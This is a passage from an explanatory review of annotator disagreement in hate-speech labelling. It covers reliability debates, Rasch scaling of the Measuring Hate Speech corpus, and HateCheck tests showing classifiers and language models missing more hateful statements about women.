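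The pattern reversed for swearing. Conservative and traditionalist coders rated the vulgar posts as more offensive, although the correlations were weaker (0.17 and 0.25). A more conservative panel would therefore tend to label more swearing and less racism as toxic, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to do the same.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservative coders rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Contrary to what the researchers expected, Black and white coders did not differ on such posts in either study, which is a reason not to use a coder's race as a stand-in for knowledge of the dialect. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of coders who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of other coders. The difference narrowly missed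 statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues describe this comparison as a pilot.

These coders all gave their own opinions without a definition, so the study measures how much opinions vary. Coders who apply written rules may vary less. A stable opinion also isn't necessarily a legitimate reading of the text. A platform that bans racism has no obvious reason to preserve the view that the post about black doctors is fine, even if some coders hold that view consistently.

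### The case for requiring agreement

Under Krippendorff's rule of replicability, researchers should not draw conclusions from labels that independent coders can't reproduce. They should clarify the instructions and test again, or drop the category. Averaging several coders' answers does not make the original data more reliable.

The best argument for this rule is that research and moderation both need labels that don't depend on who assigned them. Suppose a researcher reports that toxic comments rose from 10% to 15% in a year. If labels depend on the coder's attitudes, and the second year's coders were more traditional, the comments may not have changed at all. A reader could rule this out only if another team could apply the codebook and get the same result. Similarly, a user whose post is removed can reasonably expect that another moderator would have made the same decision.

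The rule also pushes researchers to define their labels clearly, because a team that is allowed to call any disagreement a difference of perspective has less reason to fix a vague codebook.

Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, find it paradoxical that researchers build a single "ground truth" from answers that disagree. But they are criticizing majority voting on unreliable data, which Krippendorff's rule would also exclude.

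### The case for valid disagreement

Baden and colleagues, who deny that valid coding always requires agreement, describe three ways in which coders can disagree about a text and still be recording something true:

- Ambiguity arises when a text leaves out information that the coder needs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a reader of an Israeli news site asked whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses had not yet died. This may allude to a conspiracy theory, but the words don't settle it.
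- Polysemy arises when a text has several meanings at once. A Palestinian protest sign reading "We cannot breathe since 1948" criticises Israel by comparison with American police violence, and coders may differ on whether it also criticises the United States.
- Interchangeability arises when the codebook offers two ways to record one meaning. A forecast that Donald Trump "will likely not win" can go down as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory.

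Researchers can usually force coders to agree in such cases, but Baden and colleagues argue that this increases reliability by reducing validity. If coders may count only explicit references to conspiracy theories, they will agree more but miss most of the material, because people who hold unpopular views often hint at them. The same would apply to a hate-speech codebook that counts only open attacks.

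In later work with Richard Craggs, Krippendorff proposed letting coders record every category that applies, which partly allows for multiple meanings. Baden and colleagues reply that this loses any meaning that comes from the combination of categories, as in irony, and increases the number of decisions on which coders can differ.

They count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable, meaning that the same texts divide coders in the same way whoever the coders are. A coder's bias instead recurs across the texts that person codes. They propose having many people code the same texts, estimating how much of the disagreement depends on the text, and leaving that part out when calculating reliability. But they don't give a formula for this correction or test it. Their argument also concerns meanings that the text itself supports, so it does not cover the differences in attitude that Sap and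 colleagues found. Keeping those differences requires the further argument that toxicity depends on the reader.

Textual signs of valid disagreement have also been hard to find. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six features of a text predicted disagreement among their three coders across the political science studies they re-coded. Only length did, and the coders disagreed more on longer texts. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that whether a feature predicts disagreement depends on where the boundaries between categories fall in each task.

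### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Some disagreement disappears once a team decides what it is asking coders to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive coding, which asks for the coder's own view, from prescriptive coding, which asks the coder to apply a rule. They randomly assigned 60 people to three equal groups, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's corpus.

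| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Coders given only a short definition agreed no better than those who gave their own opinions, and the tweets that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. The coders given the short definition probably relied on their own views. With detailed guidelines, most of the disagreement disappeared.

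The first two groups disagreed about much the same tweets, which is how valid disagreement should look under the test of replicability, but better guidelines removed most of that disagreement. Replicable disagreement can therefore come from gaps in the codebook as well as from the text. Baden and colleagues could answer that the guidelines merely forced agreement. The kappa of 0.78 is consistent with both explanations, so someone would have to examine the disputed tweets and judge whether the guidelines settled them sensibly or arbitrarily.

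In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016) tested whether a definition makes coders agree more. They randomly assigned 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about refugees with or without Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above each tweet. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Even the researchers, who knew several definitions, had reached only 0.38 on a larger set.

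The definition changed people's answers on one question, whether Twitter should ban a tweet, but did not make them agree more. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. Those who saw it gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases, perhaps because the definition came from Twitter's rules.

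Ross and colleagues concluded that coders need more detailed instructions, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports that conclusion. The definition in the earlier study helped about as much as the short definition in the later one. Together, the studies suggest that a definition of a few sentences is not enough, but they do not show that coders cannot label hate speech reliably.

The German data also support Baden and colleagues. Although individual answers were unreliable, the share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.90 between the two groups. The division of opinion was therefore fairly repeatable, at least for these 20 tweets.

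The choice between the two kinds of coding determines what a 3 to 2 vote means. When coders apply a rule, a split vote suggests that some of them made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. Someone should review the comment, because the majority may be wrong. Under this kind of coding, accuracy means following the rule, which is what a platform enforcing a policy needs. Facebook's moderator guidelines, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Written rules also let outsiders see what the platform treats as hateful and dispute it.

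When coders give their own views, a 3 to 2 split is itself the result. Kappa then measures only how similar those views are, so a low value does not count against the data. Accuracy against the majority label ignores the split, so it makes more sense to measure how many readers would accept a moderation decision, or how close the predicted share of coders who call a text toxic comes to the observed share. But five coders are a very small sample. Röttger and colleagues point out that representing a population takes dozens or even hundreds of coders for each text, chosen from the people whose views matter.

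Many datasets fall between the two kinds. Coders get a short definition but are not told whether to set their own opinions aside. They then disagree both because their opinions differ and because the rules have gaps, and nobody can tell afterwards which disagreements had which cause.

### Training on every coder's label

A team that wants to keep disagreement can train a model on the individual answers instead of the majority label. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this in *Dealing with Disagreements*, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had coded the posts for hate speech, about three people to each post. In the model, shared layers process the text and feed a separate output for each coder. Training adjusts each output using only the posts its coder labelled, but every label helps train the shared layers. The model can then predict how all 18 coders would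 have labelled a post.

Taking the majority of these predictions gave an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60, so a platform more worried about missed hate than false alarms might prefer the model trained on majority labels. Both models were scored against the majority label, so the comparison doesn't show how well the new one represents the minority. Results were mixed on a second dataset, about emotions, partly because some coders had labelled too few texts for the model to learn their habits.

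A clearer benefit was recognising contested posts. Davani and colleagues measured uncertainty by multiplying the share of predicted "hate" votes by the share of predicted "not hate" votes. The result is 0 for a unanimous panel, 0.24 for a 3 to 2 split and at most 0.25. This measure followed the real coders' disagreement more closely than a conventional model's confidence did. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when the model did not, so a platform could use it to choose posts for human review.

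Giving a model a separate output for each coder doesn't always help with disputed posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, where 42.6% of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Models trained in the usual way were over 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones. With an output for each coder, which keeps every label, the gap grew to 28 points. Some gap is unavoidable if the reference label on a disputed post is a 2 to 1 vote.

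One difficulty is that each coder labels few examples. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups coders who tend to agree and trains one output per group, which outperformed both majority-label training and a separate model for each coder. Another difficulty is that some labels are slips or careless work. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses coders' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. It recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods, but the test used synthetic data with known labels. Other researchers estimate how strict each coder is and adjust for it, which treats part of the disagreement as a difference in how coders use the rating scale.

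A platform must still turn the predicted votes into one decision. In jury learning, a later method by Gordon and others, a moderator chooses the make-up of a panel, and the model predicts how the panel's members would vote. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reports a test in which moderators chose panels that were more diverse than the full pool of coders, and 14% of toxicity decisions changed. The method makes the choice of judges visible, but the moderator still has to justify it.

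### Predicting the spread of labels

Some researchers now score models on how well they predict disagreement among coders. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which one task was to predict the share of coders who chose each label and the other was to predict a particular coder's answer. An earlier round covered hate speech and misogyny, but this one covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, so its results do not show how well the methods work on toxicity.

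The irony data is the closest in format to a toxicity dataset, with yes-or-no answers from 506 coders on short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit. The competition added up the errors in the "yes" and "no" shares, so predicting 60/40 when the vote was 80/20 gives a distance of 0.4. The best system's average distance was 0.422, so it missed the share of "ironic" votes by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for always predicting the most common split. For individual answers, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, against 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess.

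The winning team in the competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues gained most from showing its language model examples of each coder's earlier answers. Adding age, gender and similar details made almost no difference, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that attitudes predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did. Another team, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful. Every coder in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for people whose answers the model had never seen, which a platform would need.

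To study content moderation, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) ran four small language models on four corpora with graded ratings in *The Ghost Annotator*. Coders were unanimous on 0.5% to 36% of the texts, depending on the corpus. The lowest figure comes from a corpus with about 32 coders per text, where unanimity is much harder to reach than with six. All four models became less certain as coders disagreed more, which would help a platform send contested posts to human reviewers. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a rating that no coder had given, so a review queue based on low confidence could miss those posts.

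## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus and its scale

When three coders call a comment hateful and two don't, the two may have a higher threshold and would agree if the comment were worse. If coders differed only in this way, a statistical model could estimate each person's threshold and remove its effect from the labels. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues built a corpus for this purpose (*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, 2020). They asked coders ten questions about each comment and used the answers to place it on a continuous scale from support for a group to calls for genocide. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the public version.

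### Comments, coders and questions

The comments come from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and date from March to August 2019. Kennedy and colleagues ran 54 million of them through two programs, one estimating whether a comment was about a group such as a race or religion and the other estimating how hateful it was. They then oversampled comments that looked hateful or supportive. They used no keyword list, and every comment had some chance of selection, so weights could correct for the oversampling.

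The corpus has 50,070 comments, coded by 11,143 American crowd workers who each received $7 for a batch of 26 comments. Coders first rated a comment's sentiment and marked which groups it was about. If they marked none, they went on to the next comment. Otherwise they answered the other nine questions. The screen underlined known slurs and showed which group each might insult.

| Question | What coders judged | Difficulty | Answer options, before and after merging |
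|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | how negative the comment is | −2.62 | 5, 5 |
| Respect | how disrespectful it is to the group | −2.26 | 5, 5 |
| Attack or defend | whether it attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 5, 4 |
| Insult | whether it insults the group | −0.94 | 5, 4 |
| Status | whether it calls the group inferior | −0.51 | 5, 2 |
| Dehumanise | whether it dehumanises the group | 0.61 | 5, 2 |
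| Humiliate | whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 | 5, 3 |
| Hate speech | whether it meets a written definition | 0.86 | 3, 2 |
| Violence | whether it calls for violence | 2.22 | 5, 2 |
| Genocide | whether it calls for mass killing | 3.11 | 5, 2 |

A question's difficulty is estimated from the answers. The higher it is, the more hateful a comment must be before coders choose the more hateful answers. The last column shows how Sachdeva and colleagues merged answer options that coders had not used consistently. For example, one coder may "disagree" that a comment calls for violence while another "strongly disagrees", although both mean no. Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the five original answers to the violence question and found that on 35% of comments, no answer had more than half the votes.

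### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the basic model for tests of ability. It places pupils and exam questions on the same scale, so that a pupil's chance of a right answer depends on how far the pupil's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. In the corpus, comments take the place of pupils and hatefulness takes the place of ability. The many-facet version adds the person who does the judging:

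log (chance of an answer / chance of the next lower answer) = comment's position − question's difficulty − coder's threshold − step between the answers

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. A coder with a low threshold readily chooses the more hateful answer. The papers call the threshold "severity", which is confusing because the most "severe" coders see the least hate. The step allows some moves up the answer scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", to be harder than others. A yes-or-no question has only one step, which can be set to zero.

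Suppose a comment is at 0.5 on the scale and a yes-or-no question has a difficulty of 0. For a coder with a threshold of −1, the log-odds of "yes" are 0.5 − 0 − (−1) = 1.5. The odds are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, so the chance of "yes" is 82%. For a coder with a threshold of +1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

When a question has three possible answers, the model applies the equation to each step from one answer to the next. For the same comment and question, a coder with a threshold of 0, and steps of −1 and +1, the log-odds are 1.5 for the middle answer against the lowest and −0.5 for the highest against the middle. The probabilities of the lowest, middle and highest answers are therefore 12%, 55% and 33%.

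The two coders in the yes-or-no example would give the same answer only about 42% of the time, although both behave as the model predicts. Kennedy and colleagues therefore argue that coders need to be consistent with themselves rather than agree with each other, and that removing the effect of their thresholds replaces agreement as a check on quality. The data would fail Krippendorff's rule, since alpha was below 0.5 on every question before the merging. But a low alpha can come from erratic answers as well as from different thresholds, so it doesn't show that the model's explanation is right.

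### How overlapping batches separate comments from coders

If a coder marks most of her comments as insulting, she may have a low threshold, or she may have been given a lot of insulting comments. Her answers alone can't show which, but comparing them with the answers of other people who coded some of the same comments can.

Sometimes the coders with thresholds of −1 and +1 disagree on a shared comment, one saying "yes" and the other "no". The comment's position and the question's difficulty affect both coders equally, so they cancel out. The odds that the "yes" came from the first coder are therefore e^2, or about 7.4 to 1, however hateful the comment is. Counting how often each coder said "yes" in these disagreements reveals the difference between their thresholds. If the second coder also shares comments with a third, the first and third can be compared too, even if they never saw the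 same comment.

Kennedy and colleagues planned to have four coders rate each ordinary comment. Every batch also included six comments from a reference set that the researchers had chosen to illustrate different levels of the scale. Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. These overlaps connected all the coders in a single network, in which any two points were at most six links apart.

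Comments rated by more than one coder reveal only differences between coders. If every threshold and every comment's position rose by 1, the predicted answers would stay the same, so the zero point is a convention. More seriously, if all coders misread one kind of comment in the same way, the model estimates a higher or lower position for those comments instead of attributing the error to the coders.

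### Which coders were dropped

Some coders evidently rushed. At least six of the 26 comments in every batch (23%) were about an identity group, yet many coders marked a group in only one, which let them skip most of the questions. Kennedy and colleagues removed anyone who marked a group in fewer than 20% of comments.

They also removed coders whose answers fitted the model badly, using a statistic called infit. It divides the squared gaps between a coder's answers and the model's predictions by their expected size. A value of 1 is normal, a high value suggests random answers, and a very low one suggests that the coder kept choosing the same options. The accepted range was 0.37 to 1.9.

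These two checks removed 24% of the coders and left 8,472. Further checks, including those for very fast work, locations outside the United States and extreme thresholds, left 7,619. The published counts are inconsistent. Sachdeva and colleagues list most of the further checks but still report 8,472 coders, with 39,565 comments. A catalogue entry for the dataset, *Measuring Hate Speech*, gives 7,912 coders for the same number of comments.

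Removing coders who fit the model badly is sensible if they were careless, but it can also remove people with a different idea of hate speech. A coder who tolerates crude insults but rates polite prejudice harshly might appear erratic under a model in which everyone ranks comments in the same order. Dropping coders for poor fit therefore makes good fit among the rest weaker evidence for the model.

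### Training a classifier on the scale

Kennedy and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier. The simpler kind predicts a comment's position on the scale from its text. The other predicts how a coder would answer each of the ten questions, given the text and the coder's threshold, and then uses the Rasch model to convert the answers into a position. The researchers drew many sets of answers from the predicted probabilities, instead of using only the most likely set, so that the score would reflect the classifier's uncertainty.

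Classifiers that predicted the score directly and those that predicted the answers first did about equally well. The best direct classifier had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.08 points on the scale, and predicting the answers first gave an error of 1.12. Always predicting the average gave 2.06. The advantage of predicting the answers first is that a moderator can see whether a comment scored high because the classifier predicted a "yes" on violence or only strong disrespect.

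The direct classifier's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.84, compared with 0.66 for Perspective's toxicity score and 0.42 for its identity attack score. The comparison favours the new classifier because it was trained on scores from this scale, while Perspective was trained on other constructs labelled by other coders. Like the tests of Perspective against Jigsaw's own labels, it shows how closely a classifier reproduces an instrument's results. Kennedy and colleagues kept all ratings of each comment together in either the training data or the test data, which avoids the kind of duplication that inflated scores on Waseem and Hovy's corpus.

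### Whether hatefulness is one dimension

A single scale requires the ten questions to order comments in the same way, apart from chance. A comment that is likely to get "yes" on a difficult question should be even more likely to get "yes" on an easier one. Suppose we treat violence (difficulty 2.22) and status (difficulty −0.51) as yes-or-no questions. If a comment has an even chance of "yes" on violence, the log-odds of "yes" on status from the same coder should be 2.22 + 0.51 = 2.73, a chance of 94%. But "Beat them up if they come back" calls for violence without saying that anyone is inferior. If many comments were like this, a single scale could not describe them.

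The estimated difficulties follow the order Kennedy and colleagues expected, with sentiment the easiest and genocide the most difficult. The average scores of the reference comments also rose with the level they were chosen to illustrate. This is evidence of validity, because the data could have contradicted the theory. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. Hostility and dehumanisation had similar average scores, as did violence and genocide, and the researchers suggest merging each pair.

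They also report fit statistics for the questions, calculated much like those for coders. All lie between 0.85 and 1.19, within the usual range of 0.7 to 1.3. The status question has the worst value on the version more sensitive to surprising answers. These statistics show that answers to each question are about as predictable as the model predicts, but they can miss a second dimension that only a few questions share.

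Violence and genocide may be such a pair. Answers to these two questions correlate at 0.93, but Sachdeva and colleagues found that they correlate only weakly with answers to the other questions. One innocent explanation for the weak correlations is that calls for violence are rare, so most comments get the same answer and the answers vary little. Kennedy and colleagues used a type of correlation meant to allow for this, and the values still ranged from 0.31 to 0.93 across all pairs of questions. They do not report a sharper test, which would subtract the model's predictions from the answers and check whether the remainders for violence and genocide still correlate.

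Any such link would also affect the reported reliability of the comments' scores, which is 0.94 out of 1. The model treats each answer as separate evidence after allowing for the comment, the question and the coder. But a call for genocide is also a call for violence, and a coder who misreads a comment will probably get several questions wrong. Four coders answering ten questions each therefore provide less evidence than 40 independent answers would. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model that allowed for this dependence between answers would give a more accurate reliability figure.

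Sang and Stanton (2021) started from the view that hate speech has several dimensions. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, they collected 98 definitions and interviewed researchers. Experts sorted the resulting themes into eight groups, including the speaker, the context and the speaker's intention. Sang and Stanton used three of the groups (content, target and impact) to develop 39 candidate questions, such as whether a post "threatens violence toward a specific group" or spreads false rumours. They tested the questions on 170 people and found that some dimensions were related to coders' age and personality.

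This doesn't directly contradict the single scale. The participants rated only one hateful post and one neutral one, so the study shows how people differ in judging the same post, while Kennedy and colleagues needed to know whether thousands of different comments can be ranked in one order. Still, if people attach different weights to insult, false rumours and threats, they may rank those comments differently.

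### Whether coders differ only in their thresholds

The model gives each coder one threshold for all comments. In a second article, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether a coder's threshold changes with the group a comment is about. They estimated it twice for each of 4,276 coders, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people, while holding the difficulties constant.

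The median Black coder's threshold was 0.35 lower for comments about Black people than for comments about white people, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful answer by 1.42. For the median white coder, the multiplier was 0.97, which is almost no difference. A median Black coder with a 50% chance of answering "yes" to a comment about white people would have about a 59% chance of answering "yes" to an equally hateful comment about Black people. Liberal coders were more sensitive than conservative ones to comments about Black people relative to comments about white people, which fits the earlier finding that attitudes predict ratings of anti-Black posts.

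A further test, covering eight racial groups, added a separate adjustment for each combination of coder's group and target group. The adjustments improved the model's fit by far more than chance would explain. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern coders were more likely to choose hateful answers for comments about their own group. The effect for Latino coders was not statistically significant.

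So the assumption that each coder has a single threshold is false. A shift of 0.35 is small on a scale where the questions' difficulties span almost six points, but it is about as large as the gap between the published examples of hostility (1.18) and dehumanisation (1.51). The shift also doesn't average out, because over 80% of the coders were white, so the scores of comments about Black people mostly reflect white coders' thresholds.

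Coders' identity might also change how particular questions work. On one comment abusing a Black woman, Black coders gave higher ratings than white coders for disrespect, insult, humiliation and hate speech, but not for violence. The violence question may not work differently, though, because the comment contains no call for violence, so nearly everyone would answer "no" and a change in threshold would hardly show. If a coder has a 5% chance of answering "yes", lowering the threshold by 0.35 raises that chance to only about 7%. Kennedy and colleagues proposed testing whether questions such as the one on respect work differently for comments in African American English, but the 2022 study examined the groups that comments were about, not their dialect.

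*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence from Italy, where ten coders independently judged whether each of 3,000 comments about immigration was racist. Individual coders labelled between 379 and 1,575 comments racist, a range that different thresholds could explain. But the researchers' model, which can also sort coders into groups with different scales of racism, found two such groups. Their scales correlated at only 0.60, so a comment's position on one accounts for about 36% of the variation on the other. The groups disagreed most about politically charged language.

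A Rasch model with one scale, fitted to these data, would place each comment somewhere between the two groups' views and treat the rest of the disagreement as noise. Ten coders are too few to say how common such groups are, and the study used another language and a single question. But the Italian coders all labelled the same 3,000 comments, which makes such patterns easier to find. Coders of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus saw 26 comments each, so similar groups could exist there without being obvious.

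### What depends on the choice of questions

Kennedy and colleagues write that the scale is not specific to the particular questions, coders or comments they used. In the Rasch model, this holds for any set of questions that measure the same dimension. A good fit to the model doesn't show that the dimension is hate speech. Ten questions about swearing, shouting and bad manners might fit just as well and produce a good scale of rudeness.

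The choice of questions therefore needs its own justification. In the invented example from the start, a reader comments "Send the lot of them back" under a story about asylum seekers. None of the ten questions covers calls for a group's expulsion or exclusion. Coders might call the comment disrespectful and an attack, but would probably answer "no" on violence, genocide and dehumanisation. It would then get a moderate score, even if the team's definition treated demands for expulsion as severe. Adding a question about exclusion could change where the comment ranks relative to a crude insult.

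Some of the questions are also ambiguous. They ask about "the group(s) you previously identified", so a comment that defends Muslims by attacking Christians gets a single rating for respect. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a coder may rate the treatment of both groups together or consider only one.

The instrument can also bias all coders in the same direction. People sometimes use a slur for their own group in a friendly way. Every coder sees a warning that the word may be a slur, and the hate-speech question defines hate speech to include slurs used towards anyone, whether or not that person belongs to the group. Coders who follow these instructions will answer "yes" to a friendly greeting between two Black men that contains such a word. Because coders with high and low thresholds alike will answer "yes", the model will place the greeting higher on the scale.

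## HateCheck and sentences that differ only in the group named

A test can't reveal a classifier's mistake if the reference labels contain the same mistake, such as marking a friendly greeting hateful because it contains a slur. Researchers can expose the mistake by writing such greetings, labelling them harmless and running the classifier on them. Software engineers call this functional testing. They check one function of a program at a time, using inputs for which they know the right output, without looking at how the program works inside.

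*HateCheck*, which Röttger and others published in 2021, applies functional testing to hate speech. The team drew 59 candidate functions from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems remove posts in which people quote hate to condemn it. The team kept 29 functions for which it could write short English texts with a clear label, and left out topics such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful.

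Eighteen functions cover kinds of hate, such as threats and misspelled insults, and the other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. Most cases come from templates with a gap for the group, so "I hate [group]" yields seven cases, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained coders checked each case. The team removed every case on which fewer than four coders agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same template. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93 even before the removals, because the team had aimed to write unambiguous sentences.

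### Early results

The team tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson's tweets and one on Founta's, and two commercial services, Perspective (its "identity attack" score) and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each got right on three pairs of functions, as of December 2020 and January 2021.

| Example | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
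|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are just a [slur] to me." | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| A speaker uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way | not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter." | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| "[Group] are scum." | hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
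| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Results on the hateful and harmless cases need to be read together. Perspective caught nearly every case like "[group] are scum", but it also flagged most of the sentences that quoted such insults to condemn them. SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases only because it flagged very little. A program that flagged every case would get 69% of HateCheck right, more than either version of BERT (63% and 60%).

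The version trained on Davidson's tweets was right on 35% of the template cases about women, but on 69% to 74% of the same cases about each other group. The version trained on Founta's did worst on cases about disabled people (37%) and women (52%). Perspective was right on about 80% of the cases for every group.

### One template, seven groups

Measurement invariance requires an instrument to apply the same construct in the same way to every group. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts about Muslims and 1,000 about women, and a classifier catches 99% of the posts about Muslims and 91% of those about women. A researcher who counts the flagged posts will report 990 and 910, and may wrongly conclude that women face less hate.

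Comparing error rates on ordinary posts is a poor test of invariance because the posts about each group differ. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. They point out that posts about one group may include more borderline cases than posts about another, or be labelled less accurately, so they also swapped the group named in otherwise identical neutral sentences.

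Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, made the same kind of comparison with hateful sentences as well. They ran HateCheck on four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. Its templates include 421 that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

excess error = average over templates of (error on the group − mean error on the other six groups)

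An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Here is how four invented hateful templates would contribute to the figure for women:

| Template | Women | Immigrants | Other five groups | Excess for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | caught | caught | 1 − 0/6 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | missed | caught | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
| 3 | caught | caught | caught | 0 − 0/6 = 0 |
| 4 | missed | missed | missed | 1 − 6/6 = 0 |

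The average is 1.83 / 4 = 0.46, or 46 percentage points. The classifier missed three of the four statements about women, but template 4 adds nothing to the total because it was equally hard for every group. A classifier that missed every hateful sentence would have an excess error of zero for all seven groups, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

The next table shows the results for the real models. Excess misses are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

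| Model | Balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful statements about women and about 1% of the same statements about other groups. It also missed statements about immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. The most accurate model, DeepSeek, had the second-largest gap for women, while the least accurate, MiniMax, had no clear gap. A researcher who chose by accuracy would therefore have rejected the model that was most consistent across groups of the four tested.

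Balanced accuracy barely reflects the gap because women are one of seven groups. Hy4 missed 32 hateful cases about women in the full test. If it had caught them all, its balanced accuracy would have risen only from 0.959 to about 0.965.

### Evidence from other models

Similar gaps appear in models from other companies. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) ran HateCheck on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Cases about women made up 47.6% of the hateful cases the model missed, but only 15% of the hateful cases in the test.

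Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, compared models' scores instead of their yes-or-no answers. For 333 HateCheck templates, they subtracted the template's median score from each sentence's score to isolate the effect of the group named. All five models tested, including Perspective and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3, gave lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people, and higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims. Perspective's equal accuracy across groups in 2020 doesn't rule out such a bias, because lower scores for a group can lead to more missed hate but fewer false alarms, and the two can offset each other in the accuracy figure.

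On more natural sentences, Perspective flagged 62% of the hateful ones about women and 97% of those about Black people. When the researchers subtracted Perspective's measured bias from each score, recall for women rose to 78%, while precision fell only from 98% to 95%. The same correction had little effect on Llama Guard, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

The evidence from ordinary datasets is mixed. In their 2025 audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that posts about women were moderated most accurately. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models and found detection weakest for women, though scores for Black, Muslim and white targets were within 0.02 of the score for women. Neither comparison holds the wording fixed, so these results don't confirm or contradict the template results.

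### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song also asked each model for a brief reason with every label. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, calling it "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the version about trans people as hateful, on the grounds that the sentence expressed aversion to them "as a group".

To count such cases, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for two sets of text patterns. The first matched denials that the text targets a protected group and descriptions of it as personal or aimed at an individual. The second matched mentions of protected status. They counted a contrast when the reason for a missed statement about women matched the first set and the reason for at least one correct label on the same template matched the second. They found contrasts in 22 of 30 missed templates for Hy4, 9 of 16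 for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and neither of MiniMax's 2. Wang and Song conclude that the models change the construct, treating hostility to women as a personal matter and the same hostility to others as an attack on a group.

The conclusion is stronger than the counts justify. A model that has answered "not hateful" will naturally explain that the text is personal or attacks no protected group, and one that has answered "hateful" will name the group, so the reasons would differ somewhat whatever caused the labels. It would be more informative to compare the reasons given when models missed hateful statements about women with those given when they missed statements about other groups. The only figures that allow this are Hy4's for immigrants. Its reasons matched the denial patterns in 60% of misses for immigrants and 73% for women. Wang and Song report that Hy4 often treated hostility to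 immigrants as political commentary.

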